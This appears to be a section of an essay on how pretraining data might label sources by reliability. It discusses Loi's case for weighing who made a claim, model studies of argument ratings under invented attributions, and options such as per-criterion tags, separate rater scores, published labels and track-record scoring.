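*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that a model should consider who wrote a text as well as what it says, at least when the model can't check the text's claims. Loi calls the alternative, judging only the content, the Platonic approach. A developer might prefer that approach because labels can go wrong in so many ways. Anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but a report of what happened inside a company is testimony, and a model that ignores its source discards evidence.

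Loi's main example is testimony against interest. Suppose a tobacco company would call its new product harmless with probability 0.9 if it were harmless and 0.6 if it were harmful. Its reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Suppose also that it would admit to harm with probability 0.3 if the product were harmful and 0.01 if it weren't. An admission then has a ratio of 30, and a model that ignored the source would miss this difference.

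Current models take sources into account, but inconsistently. Loi reports a study in which five chat models and one automated evaluator rated the strength of short political arguments under different names. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. It gave a civil-rights argument almost the same score under both names. The ratings therefore seem to have depended on the fit between the source and the argument, not simply on a preference for one organisation.

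In a smaller and less controlled set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 counted a surprising position against one argument and in favor of another. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to a Social Democratic leader, partly because the position didn't fit her party. When an argument for reforming the limit was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, the model raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75 because his apparent change of mind suggested that the case was strong.

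The model was partly right to be suspicious, since the researcher had invented the attributions. Doubt about who really made an admission should reduce its weight. In the tobacco example, if fabricated admissions also appeared with probability 0.05 whether or not the product was harmful, the ratio would fall from 30 to about 6. But that doubt doesn't affect whether an argument's reasoning is sound. Loi therefore wants models to judge three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really said it.

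Loi's alternative, the Liberal approach, gives models procedures for weighing sources instead of a fixed list of verdicts. Its eight principles include showing the reasons for a judgement and where claims come from, giving credit for admissions that go against a source's own interests, and revising in response to reasons but not to pressure. A procedure is acceptable only if nobody committed to shared inquiry could reasonably reject it. A defender of the Platonic approach could reply that rules can allow for expertise and admissions against interest. Loi answers that what a source loses by contradicting its own side varies too much between people and institutions for anyone to write all the rules in advance.

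The case for considering sources is convincing, but the Liberal approach is hard to apply to pretraining. A finished model can reason about one speaker's motives and respond to a challenge, but a developer who labels a billion documents has to choose a procedure beforehand, and next-token training doesn't let the model contest a label. Loi leaves open how to put the principles into practice. The standard of reasonable rejection may not settle real disputes either, since both NewsGuard and the FTC say they are defending open debate.

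### Separate criteria and separate raters

A tag could replace the single score with the facts behind it, such as who owns the site, whether it corrects errors and how often its claims on a given subject have proved right. People who disagree about a site's overall reliability may still agree about who owns it. Much of the information for such tags already exists. NewsGuard supplies a rating for each of its criteria, along with more than 30 other fields, including details of ownership.

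Researchers have only partly tried this in pretraining. The KoCo tags have separate fields, but they describe kinds of document rather than these facts. Fan and colleagues' results with combined tags show that more detail doesn't always help.

Accuracy by subject would be the most useful field and would take the most work to measure. Someone who checks 100 political claims from an outlet that is right 60% of the time can estimate its accuracy on politics to within about 10 percentage points. Doing this for the 35,000 sources that NewsGuard covers, in each of the 21 subjects in *TRACE*, would take 73.5 million checks. Wikipedia's editors make the task manageable by rating a source separately by subject only where they have found a reason to.

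Keeping raters' scores separate takes almost no extra work. The four scores for Common Dreams average 0.44, the same as for a site that every rater scored 0.44. A tag that listed all four would show the model that experts disagree. It could also mark sites as "not rated", so that unexamined sites aren't treated as reliable. Lin and colleagues publish separate scores alongside their combined one, but no published pretraining experiment appears to have used several raters in this way, though it would be easy to add to an experiment like Fan's. Separate scores would not remove an assumption that all the raters share, so a developer would still want raters who differ in politics and method.

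### Published labels

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Wikipedia publishes its verdicts on sources and the arguments behind them, and the Olmo developers publish their training data, so anyone can examine what their filters kept. Commercial ratings are more restricted. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five example ratings and no combined score that included its data. But NewsGuard does ask an outlet to respond before marking it down on a criterion, which gives the outlet a chance to correct errors.

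If developers disclose their criteria for reliability, publishers can adjust to them. A site that adds a corrections page, for example, will look better on corrections even if it never corrects anything. Public labels also attract political pressure, as Wikipedia and NewsGuard have found. Even so, a developer who keeps labels secret is still judging sources, and the people best placed to challenge those judgements can't see them.

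### Labels earned by prediction

A source's label could instead depend on how accurate its past claims were, which is Goldman's track-record criterion. A scoring body would collect claims before the answers were known, wait for election results, court records or published statistics, and count how often each source had been right. Reputation and politics would then matter less, and an outlet's label would change when its accuracy did.

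Researchers have tried parts of this, using random tags in artificial corpora and the two river forecasters in a prompt. But nobody appears to have labeled the publishers in a real pretraining corpus based on independently settled claims.

The method needs a fair amount of data. With 100 settled claims each, a source that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time differ by about twice the random error in the comparison, which is barely enough to tell them apart. Small outlets may never make 100 claims that can be settled, and moral questions have no outcome to check against. The scoring body would also need to compare sources on questions of similar difficulty. If it drew 95% of its questions from sport, the outlet that is right about politics only 60% of the time would score 93%.
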